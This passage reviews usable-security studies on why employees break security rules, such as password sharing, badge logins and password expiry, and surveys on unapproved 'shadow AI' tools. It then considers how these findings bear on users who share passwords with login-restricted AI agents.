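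Adams and Sasse (1999) argue in *Users Are Not the Enemy* that people break security rules that clash with their work and whose purpose they can't see. They collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people, mostly about passwords. A technology company required individual passwords for group work, but the staff thought shared ones made more sense. Staff at a construction company objected to departmental passwords for personal information such as email because they wanted more protection.

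Security at the company was poor, so the construction staff could also see threats, and they looked after their own passwords very well. By contrast, one manager in the study had never seen any hacking and so did not consider it a problem.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, offer another explanation, based on interviews with 17 employees of two companies. They suggest that people weigh the benefits of each rule against its drawbacks, and have a limited willingness to comply that every demand reduces. Once it runs out, employees may refuse to comply or look for a way round the rules, according to the description of the theory in *Confident yet Concerned* (2026).

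Suppose an employee will put up with ten minutes of security work a day, and logging in and encrypting files already take nine. A new four-minute approval step would exceed that limit. The employee might skip the new step, but might just as easily stop encrypting files.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Adams and Sasse are right, an employer should explain the rule or change it to fit the work. If people have a compliance budget, removing an unrelated demand should also help. Seventeen interviews can't establish that the budget exists. A good test would remove one demand and check whether people followed a different rule more carefully.

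*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013), a larger study based on 126 interviews at an energy company, supports parts of both. Half of the employees had shared passwords with colleagues who needed access for their work, because changing permissions "would take ages". Some managers considered this normal for people who had just joined a project. In addition, 53% had put sensitive data on their own unencrypted USB drives, which were quicker to use than the company's encrypted ones.

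Kirlappos and colleagues then gave 1,256 employees a scenario in which a team had to share files before a deadline, but some members lacked permission, which would take about a week to arrange. The employees chose among four options, all of which broke the rules. The most popular, at 32.6%, was to email the restricted files to the group's whole mailing list, which the people who chose it rated the second riskiest of the four. In their comments, most people described the consequences of missing the deadline as certain and severe, and the security risk as only a possibility.

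Punishment was also unlikely. One of the three researchers had studied a company that threatened instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules. To carry out the threat, it would have had to dismiss half its staff every month.

### When the permitted way got easier

In December 2010, two obstetrics units at the University of Michigan installed badge readers on about 120 computers. Staff typed a password the first time they used a computer each day, and could then log in to it with their ID badge for the next four hours. Fontaine, Zheng and colleagues surveyed staff before and after the change for *Evaluation of a proximity card authentication system for health care settings* (2016). In the first survey, 33.8% of 71 respondents said they had used a computer under someone else's login. In the second, 6.1% of 33 respondents said they had done so since the readers were installed.

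The real fall was probably smaller, because the earlier question had no time limit and the later one covered only three months. With 33 answers, the true figure after the change could also have been as high as 20%. Still, the result fits what staff said about borrowing logins to save time, since the badge made their own login quick to use. The university later installed 4,000 readers at about $80 each.

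In *Comparing Access-Control Technologies*, Bauer, Cranor and colleagues tested ordinary keys to office doors against Grey, a system that opened doors by smartphone and let owners grant access on request. According to *Smart Phones*, a class presentation on the research by Khasymski (2009), 29 people used Grey for 11 months, and the researchers compared who could open each door with whom its owner wanted to let in. With keys, owners couldn't approve a request while they were away, and people hid spare keys that others could find. Grey matched the owners' wishes more closely than keys did and was stricter overall, even though granting access was easier. In 13 of 244 rules, it was stricter than the owner wanted. The study considered only the owners' needs, so it doesn't show how often visitors had to wait.

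Extra friction doesn't always make people less careful. Habib, Emami-Naeini and colleagues surveyed 356 American workers for *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies* (2018) and found no sign that forced password changes led to weaker passwords or more reuse, as critics had predicted they would. This is evidence against a simple version of the compliance budget, though the workers were describing their own habits.

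Many of those workers had complied in ways that largely defeated the purpose, such as adding digits to the old password. Habib and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which software given people's old passwords guessed 17% of their new ones within five tries. They also cite a NIST survey of 4,573 government employees, which estimated that changing passwords every 90 days took each person 12.4 hours a year. Most of those employees also made only minor changes to their passwords. A user who approves every request from an agent without reading it similarly complies with the control while largely defeating its purpose.

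A reward can also change behaviour, but perhaps not by much. Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2018), in *The Rewards and Costs of Stronger Passwords in a University*, studied a university with 100,000 staff and students that let people keep stronger passwords for longer, up to 350 days. The average lifetime of a new password rose from 146 to 170 days, with little change in the first three months. But people were four times as likely to need a reset for a password that lasted more than 300 days as for one that lasted 100, which offset some of the effort they saved. These figures come from records of nearly 200,000 password changes, so they are more reliable than surveys.

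### Unapproved AI tools

Many employees now use AI tools their employer hasn't approved, which are often called shadow AI. The surveys in the table appear in Particle.news' *Shadow AI Becomes Second-Largest Shadow IT Risk at Work, New Report Finds*, Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*, MarketingProfs, Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* and HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.

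| Company behind the survey | Date | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 2025 | 5,200 office and other knowledge workers | 27% had used unapproved AI tools |
| Lenovo | December 2025 and January 2026 | 6,000 employees in 12 countries | Between a fifth and a third used AI outside the IT department's control |
| Cybernews | August 2025 | 1,003 American workers | 59% used unapproved AI tools |
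| Microsoft | October 2025 | 2,003 British employees | 71% had used unapproved AI tools, 51% every week |
| Resume Now | May 2026 | 1,020 employees | 76% had used AI tools they found themselves |

Several of these companies sell a remedy. Microsoft sells AI assistants to employers, 1Password sells access-control software, and Lenovo sells computers and IT services to businesses. The wording of the questions also matters, because using a tool you found yourself may not break any rule. In Resume Now's survey, 41% of respondents had received no AI tools, training or guidance from their employer.

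Blocked tasks are only one reason people use unapproved tools. In Microsoft's survey, 41% said they used the tools they were used to in their personal lives, and 28% said their company provided no approved tool. Managers often allow it, as they did with password sharing at the energy company. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew and approved. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved tools themselves.

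The security company BlackFog asked 2,000 British and American employees about the tradeoff more directly. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 60% would accept security risks to work faster or meet a deadline, and 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed. The survey answers are opinions, and BlackFog sells protection against data leaks.

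### How far the comparison with agents holds

The workplace evidence applies best when an isolated agent stops at a login page shortly before a deadline and the user can restart it by pasting in a password. As in the energy company's scenario, the user must choose between a certain missed deadline and a possible theft. The user may also have fewer qualms than an employee about sharing the password, because it is their own and often no employer forbids it. They probably can't see the danger of prompt injection, and Adams and Sasse found that people tend to disregard threats they can't see.

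The comparison is weaker when the user can easily do the task themselves. A medical student without an account can't read the patient's record, but the owner of a phone account can log in and download the bill in a few minutes. If the bill isn't needed yet, the owner can also put it off. In either case, isolation makes the agent less useful without leading anyone to share a password.

A restriction built into the system is harder to get round, but people may still satisfy it in a way that defeats its purpose. Koppel and colleagues describe a hospital where a doctor had to sign each death certificate with a thumbprint. The thumbprint reader recognised only one doctor's thumbs, so that doctor signed all the certificates, including those for other doctors' patients. At another hospital, the restriction held but interrupted people's work. The system refused a second login while the first was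 still open, so a nurse who had already dressed for surgery had to take off her gown or shout for a colleague to log her out.

In July 2026, a built-in restriction stopped the agent in OpenAI's cloud browser from getting past a login page, even if the user pasted a password into the chat. The user could still have switched to an agent that could log in. The surveys of unapproved AI tools suggest that many employees would be willing to switch, unless their employer blocked the other agent too.

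Hassidim and colleagues recommend that hospitals officially allow staff to give themselves full permissions for one action, with the system notifying a senior doctor or security officer. They did not test this proposal, which resembles a just-in-time credential with a person checking its use afterwards. They also warn that stricter logins could lead staff to leave smart cards out for each other or return to paper.

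Agents already have a similar option, which is to hand the login to the user. With autofill, approving a login is quicker than pasting the password, so the user has little reason to paste it. Users are more tempted to share the password for work that runs while they are away, such as a daily check of a sales dashboard, because saving it where the agent can read it would mean they didn't have to be present at each login.
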